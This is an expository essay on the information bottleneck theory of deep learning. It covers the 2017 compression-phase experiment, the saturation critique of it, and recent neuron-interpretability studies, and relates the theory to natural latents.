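# The information bottleneck theory of deep learning as a precedent for natural latents

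## Mutual information, sufficient statistics and the information bottleneck

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning proposes that as a neural network learns, its layers drop details of the input that are irrelevant to the answer. It also holds that a trained network ends up close to an optimum that one could in principle compute from the statistics of the data alone. The theory drew wide attention when Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that small networks compress their input during most of their training. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, later concluded that none of the theory's three main claims held in general.

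The newer theory of natural latents uses the same mathematics for another purpose. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one agent's model of the world must be a function of the concepts in another agent's model, provided the two models make the same predictions. Both theories describe learned representations in bits. What the bottleneck theory's failure implies for natural latents depends on whether the fault was in its mathematics or in the measurements that connected the mathematics to actual networks. This section begins with the mathematics.

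### Neural networks

A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each sum. The results are the layer's output, which becomes the next layer's input.

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is a common activation function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. It saturates at both ends, so sums of 5 and 50 give almost identical outputs just under 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it saturates only at the negative end and its output has no upper limit.

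Training sets a network's weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error on the training examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. A network generalizes if it also does well on examples it was not trained on. Large networks often generalize even when they have enough weights to memorize the training set, and the bottleneck theory is partly an attempt to explain why. Most networks are deterministic, meaning that each layer is a fixed function of the input.

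### Measures of information

Let X be a random variable that takes the value x with probability p(x). Its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

is roughly the average number of bits it takes to specify the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because the outcome is seldom a surprise.

The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the average number of bits still missing about X once T is known. It is zero exactly when T determines X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

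I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Suppose X is a fair bit and T is a copy sent over a noisy wire that flips each bit with probability 0.1. X has 1 bit of entropy, and about 0.47 bits remain once T is known, written H(X|T), so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

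The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, p and q, over the same variable:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂( p(x)/q(x) ).

KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per observation needed to encode data from p with a code designed for q. It changes if p and q are swapped. Treating a fair coin as one that lands heads 90% of the time adds about 0.74 bits per toss, while the opposite mistake adds about 0.53. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of X and T and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Wentworth and Lorell state the approximation errors of natural latents in KL divergence and conditional entropy, so both theories use these quantities.

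Most of the arguments below rest on two properties of mutual information. The first is the data processing inequality. If T depends on Y only through X, written as the Markov chain Y → X → T, then I(T;Y) is at most I(X;Y) and at most I(X;T). So no processing of X, random or deterministic, can add information about Y.

The other property is invariance. Re-encoding T by an invertible map leaves I(X;T) and I(T;Y) unchanged. This is useful for neural networks because two layers can carry the same information in entirely different neurons, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accordingly treat a whole layer as one variable. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that mutual information doesn't measure how easy the information is to extract. A photograph and a reversibly scrambled version of it carry the same information about what the photograph shows, but only the original is easy to read. When the label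 is a deterministic function of the input, mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They address this by adding a little noise to the rule, so that inputs near the boundary between two classes get uncertain labels.

### Sufficient statistics

The concept of a sufficient statistic is much older than neural networks. A summary T = t(X) is sufficient for Y if it keeps all the information X has about Y, that is, if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). For example, in a hundred tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information about it.

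The full record of the tosses is also sufficient, but trivially so. Requiring a minimal sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic, rules out such cases. The number of heads is minimal in this sense. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to picture: any irreversible processing of a minimal sufficient statistic loses some information about Y.

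When X takes finitely many values, merging all values that give the same conditional probabilities for Y produces a minimal sufficient statistic. The data processing inequality lets us restate the definition as an optimization problem: among all summaries T with I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), find the one with the smallest I(X;T). Cvitkovic and Koliander point out that this equivalence holds only for discrete variables. For a continuous X, a solution to the optimization problem need not be a minimal sufficient statistic. This is a problem for a theory of neural networks, because their activations are normally treated as continuous.

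There is a more basic difficulty, which is that the recipe may merge nothing. In realistic data almost every input leads to slightly different probabilities for Y, so the minimal sufficient statistic can be nearly as large as X itself. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, give the classical form of the problem: the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the size of the sample, except for a special class of distributions called exponential families, to which coin tosses belong. (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for that class. This seems too strong, at least for finite X, where the recipe always yields one. It is the small ones that are rare.)

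So one relaxes the problem in two ways. T may be a random function of X, described by probabilities p(t|x), and T may lose some of the information about Y. Instead of a hard constraint there is now a price β on each bit about Y, and the task is to choose p(t|x) so as to

minimize I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

This is the information bottleneck objective.

### What the objective does

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced the objective in *The information bottleneck method*, but they derived it from rate-distortion theory instead. This theory of lossy compression gives the smallest number of bits that will keep the average error of a reconstruction below some limit. It requires a measure of error, and for many signals nobody knows the right one. In their example, a transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave and preserves everything that matters to someone who wants the words,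 but it is of little use to someone who wants to identify the speaker. They therefore used a second variable, Y, to define what counts as relevant. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note, Witsenhausen and Wyner had studied a slightly different form of the same problem in 1975, for purposes unrelated to learning.

The parameter β is the number of bits about X that one is willing to keep in T to gain one bit about Y. At β = 0, the best T is a constant, which carries no information. As β grows, the best T becomes more detailed.

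It does not do so right away. By the data processing inequality I(T;Y) is at most I(X;T), so for any β up to 1 the objective cannot fall below zero, and a constant T already achieves zero. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, studied where the threshold lies in practice, and it can be much higher than 1. They trained a bottleneck model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping a fifth of the labels at random. Below β = 3.25 it learned nothing and guessed at chance, and above that value accuracy rose sharply. With heavier noise the threshold could reach about 500. (Some authors attach β to I(X;T) instead, so that a large β means more compression. Here it always multiplies I(T;Y).)

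Tishby and colleagues also showed what an optimal T looks like. It satisfies

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) · 2^(−β D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t) )),

with D in bits. An input x goes mostly to those values t that make nearly the same predictions about Y as x does, and β controls how strict the matching is. The KL divergence ends up in the role of the error measure, though nobody chose it in advance. Since p(t) and p(y|t) themselves depend on p(t|x), the formula defines the solution only implicitly. One can iterate it together with the equations for those two distributions until they settle, but this needs the full joint distribution of X and Y, and the result may be only a local optimum.

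Every representation T corresponds to a point with horizontal coordinate I(X;T) and vertical coordinate I(T;Y). Tishby and colleagues called the space of these points the information plane in 1999. The bottleneck curve gives the largest attainable I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T). It rises and flattens out, with slope 1/β at the solution for a given β. The curve depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y, so it is a standard independent of any particular network.

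### An example with two bits

Let X be two fair, independent bits and let Y be the first of them. Then H(X) = 2 and I(X;Y) = 1.

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits (T = X) | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping both bits, at the point (2,1), is sufficient, but the second bit is unnecessary. The first bit alone, at (1,1), is the minimal sufficient statistic. It has the lowest objective for every β above 1, while the constant at (0,0) has the lowest objective for β below 1.

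If T shows the first bit with probability α and a blank otherwise, it gives the point (α, α), between (0,0) and (1,1). This point is on the curve because I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;T). So the bottleneck curve here is a straight diagonal up to (1,1) and flat from there on. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) proved in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that the curve has this shape, with its corner at (H(Y), H(Y)), whenever Y is discrete and a deterministic function of X.

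Because the curve has this shape, every β above 1 selects the same corner, so varying β does not trace out the curve. The optimal points along the diagonal also include representations like the one with the blanks, which randomly gives either the full answer or no answer, so a representation can be on the curve without being interesting. Kolchinsky and colleagues think most real classification tasks are of this kind, partly because each input in a training set usually appears once, with one label.

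### The layers of a network as a chain

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, brought this apparatus to deep learning. They observed that each layer of an ordinary network computes its output from the previous layer alone. The layers T₁, T₂ and so on therefore form a Markov chain that runs from the label Y through the input X to the network's prediction Ŷ:

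Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Ŷ.

The data processing inequality then applies at every step, so information about X or Y that is lost at one layer cannot reappear at a later one. Plotted in the information plane, the layers of a network form a path that never moves right or up as the network gets deeper. Comparing a layer with the bottleneck curve shows how much irrelevant detail it still carries. Saxe and colleagues criticized the theory, but they saw the appeal of a common measure for comparing very different architectures.

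When a classifier has low error and the labels are deterministic, its last layer carries nearly all of H(Y), and every earlier layer must carry at least as much information about Y. As Kolchinsky and colleagues pointed out, the layers can then differ in how much they compress the input but hardly at all in how well they predict the label.

Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that compression helps a network generalize, using a bound that Shamir, Sabato and Tishby had published in 2010. If T takes K distinct values, an estimate of I(T;Y) from n examples can overstate the true value by an amount of order K|𝒴|/√n, where |𝒴| is the number of labels. This amount does not depend on the size of X. Tishby and Zaslavsky then replaced K with an effective count of 2^I(X;T), so that each bit of compression halves the possible overstatement. From this they concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization".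 The argument does not quite establish this, because a worst-case bound only limits how large the error can be, and a network with a loose bound may still generalize well.

They were more cautious about training. They saw no reason to believe that the training algorithms of the time would reach the optimal point. They thought getting closer to the curve would require random mappings between layers, which ordinary networks lack. They also conjectured that the best positions for layers lie just past critical values of β, where the structure of the optimal representation changes.

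The proposal still frames the subject, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes it as a starting point. Tishby and Zaslavsky presented it in 2015 without measurements, and the information plane in their paper is a qualitative sketch of a hypothesized path for the layers of a typical network. Replacing the sketch with data required estimating I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for every layer of a real network while it trained.

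## The 2017 experiment that reported a compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got these estimates by choosing a task so small that they could list every possible input. Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, especially when the variables have many dimensions, but it can be calculated by counting if the full joint distribution of X and Y is known.

### The task and the networks

Each input was a string of 12 bits, and all 4,096 possible inputs were equally likely, so H(X) was 12 bits. The bits represented 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, each on or off, and the label depended only on properties of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby count 64 groups of patterns under this symmetry, and all patterns in a group have the same label probabilities. Knowing the group is therefore enough to predict the label as well as possible, and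 specifying one of 64 groups takes at most 6 bits. So at least half of the information in the input is irrelevant to the label, and a network could in principle discard it without making its predictions less accurate.

To generate the labels they computed a number f(x) for each pattern and compared it with a threshold θ. They then softened the comparison so that patterns near the threshold got uncertain labels:

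p(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(f(x) − θ))).

They set θ to make the two labels about equally common, and made γ large enough to keep I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits. The labels were only slightly random, since labels with no randomness would have given 1 bit.

The networks were fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, with tanh activations in all but the final layer, which used a similar S-shaped function. For the runs that compare different amounts of training data, the paper instead lists widths of 12-10-8-6-4-2-1. Those widths imply 282 connections, the same number as in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017). The networks were trained by stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label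 a low probability. There was no explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. The researchers repeated the training 50 times, each time with new random initial weights and a new random choice of training examples.

A tanh neuron outputs a number between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal intervals and recorded only which interval each neuron's output fell into. The variable T for a layer is the list of intervals for all its neurons. They computed this list for all 4,096 inputs, including those left out of training, and counted how often each list occurred.

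Because the network is deterministic, each input produces exactly one list, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) is the entropy of the lists. I(X;T) is 12 bits if every input produces its own list, and 1 bit if the inputs divide evenly between two lists. A fall in the measured I(X;T) means that more inputs share a list, although the network still computes with the unrounded values. The same counts, together with the known label probabilities, give I(T;Y). Since the calculation covers all inputs and uses the true labelling rule, a high I(T;Y) reflects good generalization and can't come from memorizing the training set.

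### Fitting, then compression

Before training, the early layers already carried most of the information about both the input and the label, because even random weights preserve much of it. The deeper layers had lost much of this information. Over the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), I(T;Y) rose in every layer. During this fitting phase, I(X;T) stayed roughly constant or rose slightly, according to Quanta Magazine. In the compression phase that followed, I(X;T) fell for most of the remaining epochs, out of a total of up to 10,000.

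The 50 networks followed very similar paths through the information plane and finished close together, even though their weights started out unrelated, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged the paths. They also saw the two phases on tasks without the spherical symmetry.

The rise in I(T;Y) is expected, because the loss rewards correct predictions. The fall in I(X;T) is more surprising, because the loss does not reward a layer for dropping information about the input, and the experimenters had added no penalty for keeping it.

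They then varied the amount of training data, using 5%, 45% and 85% of the inputs. The fitting phase looked much the same for small and large samples. With 85% of the inputs, or about 3,500 examples, the layers' information about the labels mostly kept rising during compression. With 5%, or about 200 examples, compression also removed a substantial part of that information. They compared this to overfitting and attributed most of it to the compression phase, which made the layers simpler but removed relevant details along with irrelevant ones. Stopping training early would have avoided the loss.

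The same compression accompanied better generalization when data was plentiful and worse generalization when it was scarce. This makes sense because a network can only learn which details are irrelevant from its training examples, and 200 examples leave out many distinctions that matter to the true rule. So a falling I(X;T) is not by itself a sign that a network is learning to generalize.

A further set of runs, with training sets from 3% to 85% of the inputs, supports the same conclusion. With more training data, the final layers came closer to the bottleneck curve and held more information about the label. But the middle layers also ended up with more information about the input, because more of its details turned out to be useful. Across these runs, the networks that generalized best were not simply the ones that had compressed most.

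### The diffusion argument

To explain the compression phase, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the mean of each layer's gradient with its standard deviation across batches of examples. Early in training the mean was much larger, so the gradients from different batches mostly pointed in similar directions. Around epoch 350 this reversed. The training error and the mean gradient were now small, and the variation between batches was larger than the mean. They called the two regimes drift and diffusion, and the switch between them coincided with the start of compression in the information plane.

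Their argument from there has five steps:

1. Once the training error is low, each update consists mostly of noise.
2. The weights then wander at random, but only among settings that keep the training error low.
3. Given enough time, such a random walk spreads out over the permitted settings and approaches the distribution of weights with the highest entropy that the constraint allows.
4. This in turn maximizes H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's output is known.
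5. Since H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) must fall.

Quanta Magazine explains this informally with photographs of dogs, some of which have houses in the background. A network might at first link houses with dogs, but successive batches push the relevant weights in conflicting directions, and the link fades. The link between dogs and the features common to all dogs remains because losing it would raise the error.

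The gradient measurements support the first step, and the second is a reasonable reading of them. The fourth step is weak. As Saxe and colleagues objected, the entropy that diffusion maximizes describes how the weights vary between training runs, while H(X|T) describes uncertainty about the input in one network with fixed weights. There is no general reason for a network drawn from a high-entropy distribution of weights to have a high H(X|T).

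Growth in the weights may also explain the compression. The weights grew considerably during training, which is why Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the gradients by the size of the weights. Larger weights push tanh neurons toward their saturated ends, where many different inputs land in the same interval. This lowers the measured I(X;T) whether or not the weights diffuse. Networks with ReLU neurons, which do not saturate at the upper end, later turned out not to show the compression phase.

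### Depth

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the main benefit of having many layers is faster compression, which would be valuable if compression takes up most of the training. They trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the inputs. The network with one hidden layer had still not reached a high I(T;Y) after 10,000 epochs, while the output layer of the network with six had all of the label information within 400.

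Their explanation again relies on diffusion. In simple diffusion, entropy grows only with the logarithm of time, so the time needed grows exponentially with the entropy to be gained. If the required compression corresponds to 6 units of entropy, measured with natural logarithms, a single layer needs a time proportional to e⁶, or about 403. Six layers that contribute 1 unit each need only 6e, or about 16, even if they compress one at a time. Each layer starts from the compressed output of the previous one, so it has less left to remove.

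The arithmetic is correct, but it fits the experiment less well than it appears to. In the network whose gradients were measured, diffusion took over around epoch 350, just before the 400-epoch mark. Unless the deeper networks switched to diffusion much earlier, most of their advantage must have come from faster fitting, which the diffusion argument does not cover. The deeper networks also had more weights, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of depth.

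### Did the layers reach the optimum?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby separately tested the claim that trained layers end up near the bottleneck curve. For each trained layer, they took the label probabilities p(y|t) from the binned outputs and used the formula for an optimal representation to compute the ideal p(t|x) for a range of values of β. They then picked the β whose ideal p(t|x) was closest to the layer's actual p(t|x), in average KL divergence.

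The layers lay very close to the information bottleneck curve, and its slope at those points agreed with 1/β for the fitted values. β decreased from one layer to the next, so deeper layers matched more compressed optimal representations. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the layers satisfied the bottleneck equations to within numerical precision. They also argued that diffusion slows down near critical values of β, which would explain the 2015 conjecture that layers settle there.

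On this task, however, being close to the curve is weak evidence. I(X;Y) is 0.99 bits, and a representation that records only the more likely label keeps about 1 bit about the input and carries more than 0.95 bits about Y. Beyond that point the curve is almost flat, so any layer that predicts the label well must lie just below it, whether it keeps 2 bits about the input or all 12. This is nearly the shape that Kolchinsky and colleagues derived for deterministic labels. The agreement between the slopes is a more demanding test, though each layer had its own fitted β.

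### Are single neurons meaningful?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also concluded from the diffusion phase that a huge number of different networks must perform about equally well, since they took the final weights to be wherever a random walk happened to end. As evidence, they reported that the incoming weights of different neurons in a layer were hardly correlated. They inferred that attempts to interpret single weights, or even single neurons, can be meaningless.

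This doesn't quite follow, because there can be a huge number of equally good networks that all have readable neurons. For example, shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives a network with different weights in which every neuron still does the same job. Finding out whether neurons have meanings requires looking at the neurons themselves, because an invertible map can thoroughly mix a layer's neurons without changing the layer's position in the information plane.

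Many of the researchers who did look became pessimistic too, in their case because neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to store them in overlapping combinations. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still started from the view that each neuron contributes to multiple features of the computation. A common remedy is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the neurons' activity in terms of a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

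Several studies from 2026 dispute the need for this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the neurons of language models are already as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish the earlier, pessimistic view, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, so most neurons have two.) Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

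Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single function and how weak a response must be to be ignored. His account of how neurons acquire their functions bears directly on the diffusion argument. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Each change was a small extension of the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might take the combination for an accident of training, because "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing visibly in common.

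Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view at Anthropic by studying what a neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model promotes the word "John" for two largely unrelated triggers, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as the pessimists had said, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

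*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also gives some evidence on how much of a neuron's activity such descriptions need to cover. The experiments used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

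According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raises a more specific objection. Across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number of them, to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token (a word or piece of a word) in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron is readable, explaining what a large model does with one word may therefore involve a great many neurons. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% figure itself.

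None of these studies looked at tanh networks with a few dozen neurons, so the 2017 remark may be right about the networks it was based on. But it now looks wrong as a general statement about trained networks. These language models were also trained by gradient descent on random batches, yet many of their neurons have roles that people can describe and test.

### Stated limits and early reception

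Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that their experiment was small. Large real-world problems would require estimating the mutual information from samples, which they did not cover in the paper. They wrote that the two phases seemed to be a general property of stochastic gradient descent but needed checking on larger problems. They did not know what determines where the layers converge for a given amount of data. Their main conclusion was that compression can explain the success of deep learning if the findings hold for general networks and tasks. Still, they were convinced that the results were general, and expected the transitions to be even sharper in larger networks.

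Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also included a section on what they called the crucial role of noise, by which they meant the uncertainty that the softened threshold adds to the labels. That noise is part of the task, and the networks themselves had none. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky had thought that layers would need random mappings to get closer to the bottleneck curve. The 2017 paper gave this role to the noise of gradient descent, but that noise is present only during training, and the trained network is still a fixed function of its input. The rounding into 30 intervals was also part of the measurement, not the network.

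The work reached a wide audience through a video of Tishby's talk in Berlin in the summer of 2017. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote to him that it was rare to hear a talk with "a really original idea" that might answer a major puzzle. Quanta Magazine, which quotes the email, also spoke to Alex Alemi of Google Research, who thought the bottleneck could be useful for designing new training objectives and architectures. Andrew Saxe was more doubtful, pointing out that some very large networks generalize well without a long compression phase because researchers stop their training early. Tishby replied that those networks differed from standard ones. He and Shwartz-Ziv had by then seen the same two phases, with an even sharper transition, in a network with 330,000 connections trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and he said he was "completely convinced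 now that this is a general phenomenon."

### Three separate claims

Saxe was the lead author of the critique that followed. Saxe and colleagues divided the theory into three claims:

1. Training has two phases, a fitting phase and then a compression phase.
2. Compression causes the good generalization of deep networks.
3. The noise in stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.

The evidence for these claims differed greatly in quality. The two phases appeared in 50 runs and on several tasks. Saxe and colleagues also saw them when they ran the original code with 256 examples per batch. So the observation is reproducible, at least in small tanh networks with binned outputs.

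The claim about generalization had much less support. Label information rose during compression when there was plenty of data, and the 2015 bound gave a theoretical reason to expect a connection between compression and generalization. But label information fell during compression in the runs on 5% of the data, and no run varied the amount of compression while holding everything else fixed.

The evidence that gradient noise caused the compression was that noise came to dominate the gradients at about the same time as compression began, near epoch 350, plus an argument with a gap in it. This could be tested directly by computing each gradient from the entire training set. Doing so removes the differences between batches, so by the diffusion argument the compression should largely disappear.

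## Repeating the experiment with other activation functions

Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks in two ways, updating the weights either after each randomly chosen example or once per pass through the whole training set (full-batch training). With both methods, the networks followed much the same paths through the information plane, and the tanh layers compressed strongly.

They also looked for gradient noise without compression. The switch from drift to diffusion occurred in every network they examined, including ReLU networks and networks with no activation function, whose hidden layers did not compress. So the timing near epoch 350 was probably a coincidence, and there is little support left for the claim that gradient noise causes compression, at least in networks of this size.

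Something else must have made the measured I(X;T) fall. The main suspect was the tanh function.

### Replacing tanh with ReLU

After reproducing the 2017 result, Saxe and colleagues changed the activation function of the hidden layers to ReLU. They also had to change the measurement, because 30 intervals between −1 and 1 would not cover a ReLU neuron's range. They trained the network, found the smallest and largest outputs at any point in training, and divided that range into 100 equal bins. With these bins, I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, but the network still generalized well.

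The toy task or the crude estimator might have been to blame, so they repeated the comparison on MNIST. The network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons. For this they used a kernel density estimator, which treats each neuron's output as if it carried Gaussian noise of variance σ² and asks how well the noisy outputs would identify the input. If hᵢ is the list of a layer's outputs for image i, and there are P images, then

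I(X;T) ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ].

If every image produces outputs far from those of every other image, only the j = i term contributes noticeably to the inner sum, and the bound equals log₂ P, or 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images. If all images produce the same outputs, the bound is zero. A falling estimate therefore means that the outputs for different images have moved closer together relative to σ. Saxe and colleagues set σ² to 0.1.

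On MNIST, the tanh network compressed again. In the ReLU network, only the output layer compressed, and that layer used a saturating function. These results come from a single training run because the calculation took a lot of computing time, and three layers had only 20 neurons because the estimator gets worse as layers get wider. But the same estimator gave the same pattern on the original task, averaged over 50 runs, although it showed less compression in the tanh network than binning had.

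They tried two further functions on that task. Softsign, x/(1+|x|), saturates at both ends like tanh but more slowly, and the network compressed less with it than with tanh. Softplus, ln(1+eˣ), is a smoothed ReLU, and the network did not compress with it. The amount of compression followed the amount of saturation. This is better evidence that saturation causes compression than the comparison of tanh with ReLU alone, since those two functions differ in several ways.

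These measurements suggest that the two claimed phases of training are largely a property of certain activation functions, not of stochastic gradient descent in general.

### A network with one hidden neuron

A very small model shows how saturation produces the effect. An input X, drawn from a standard normal distribution, passes through a weight w to a hidden neuron with output h = tanh(wX). Saxe and colleagues call this a three-neuron network, counting the input and the output. T is the bin that h falls into, out of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

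As in the 2017 experiment, I(X;T) is just the entropy of T. The probability that h lands in the bin between a and b is

Φ(atanh(b)/w) − Φ(atanh(a)/w),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and atanh is the inverse of tanh. Adding up −p log₂ p over the 30 bins gives the following values:

| Weight w | Where the outputs fall | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Practically all in the two middle bins | 1.00 |
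| 1 | 2.7% to 4.7% in each of the 30 bins | 4.88 |
| 10 | 87% in the two end bins | 2.04 |
| 100 | 98.7% in the two end bins | 1.15 |

With a tiny weight, all outputs are close to zero and T records only whether X is positive or negative. It records this one bit because, with 30 bins, zero is the boundary between two bins. If there were 31, zero would be in the middle of a bin, and the information would be about 0.015 bits.

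As w grows, the outputs spread out. At w = 1 they fill the bins almost evenly, so the mutual information is close to the maximum for 30 bins, log₂ 30 or 4.91 bits. As w grows further, more inputs push the neuron's output to one end of its range. At w = 100, any input further than 0.017 from zero lands in an end bin, so T is again little more than the sign of X. The 0.15 bits beyond the one bit for the sign come from the few inputs closer to zero.

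In exact arithmetic, the neuron loses no information about X at any of these weights, because tanh is strictly increasing and so h always determines X. The weight only changes how many of the neuron's outputs fall into different bins.

Weights also tend to grow during training, which moves a tanh network down the table from top to bottom. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function of its input, and it needs larger weights to learn a nonlinear rule. Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the weights grew and that the outputs of the tanh network's last three layers ended up in the top and bottom bins. Saturation would also explain why the compression phase is so slow. A saturated neuron barely responds to small changes in its weights, so its gradient is very small and learning slows down. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed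 the slowness to diffusion.

For ReLU, half of the inputs are negative and all give an output of zero. The rest give wX. Doubling w spreads these over twice as many bins of the same width, which adds 1 bit for half of the inputs, or half a bit on average. Once w is large compared with the bin width Δ, the total is approximately

I(X;T) ≈ 1 + ½ [ log₂(w/Δ) + 1.05 ].

The first term is the bit that records the sign of X, and the 1.05 comes from the shape of half a bell curve. The outputs have no upper limit where they could pile up, so the measured information keeps rising as long as the weights grow.

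The formula also casts doubt on the ReLU result. Changing the weight only rescales the neuron's function of X, so the increase comes entirely from holding Δ fixed. The model can therefore explain both the ReLU network's rise and the tanh network's fall as artifacts of the measurement. Saxe and colleagues were aware of the problem. They re-measured the same tanh network with bins spaced evenly in the neuron's weighted sum, before the tanh, which makes the bins narrower near outputs of −1 and 1. The compression then disappeared from most layers.

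They also described a family of linear networks with one hidden neuron that compute the same function but differ in measured information. Dividing the first weight, w, by c and multiplying the second by c leaves the output unchanged. With noise of variance σ² on the hidden neuron, however, the information is ½ log₂(1 + w²/(c²σ²)). If w and σ are both 1, this is 0.5 bits for c = 1 and 0.007 bits for c = 10. Since all these networks generalize identically, a measurement of this kind cannot by itself explain how well a network generalizes.

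### Compression and generalization

Saxe and colleagues separately tested the claim that compression causes good generalization. They used linear networks, in which each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. These networks can only learn linear rules, but with several layers they learn in a complicated way and can overfit badly.

A "teacher" network with random weights generated the data, with noise added to its outputs, and a "student" network learned from the examples. The student's true error on new data is easy to calculate because it depends only on the noise in the labels and how far the student's overall weights are from the teacher's. The mutual information also has an exact formula, since normally distributed inputs give every layer of a linear network normally distributed outputs. Without noise the information would be infinite, so it was calculated as if each hidden neuron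 carried noise of variance 1. Because the formula is exact, the results can't be due to a bad estimator, but they could be due to the choice of noise.

One student generalized well, and its hidden layer did not compress. Another overfitted substantially and lost information about the labels, again without compressing. It had as many training examples as inputs, which is the worst case for overfitting in a linear network. (The paper gives 100 inputs and 100 examples for both students, which is probably a slip, because it presents only the second as the matched case.) Finally, they trained tanh networks on 30% of the original 12-bit data. These overfitted modestly while continuing to compress. Together with the earlier runs, this gives an example of every combination:

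| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh, original set-up | Tanh, 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU; first linear student | Second linear student |

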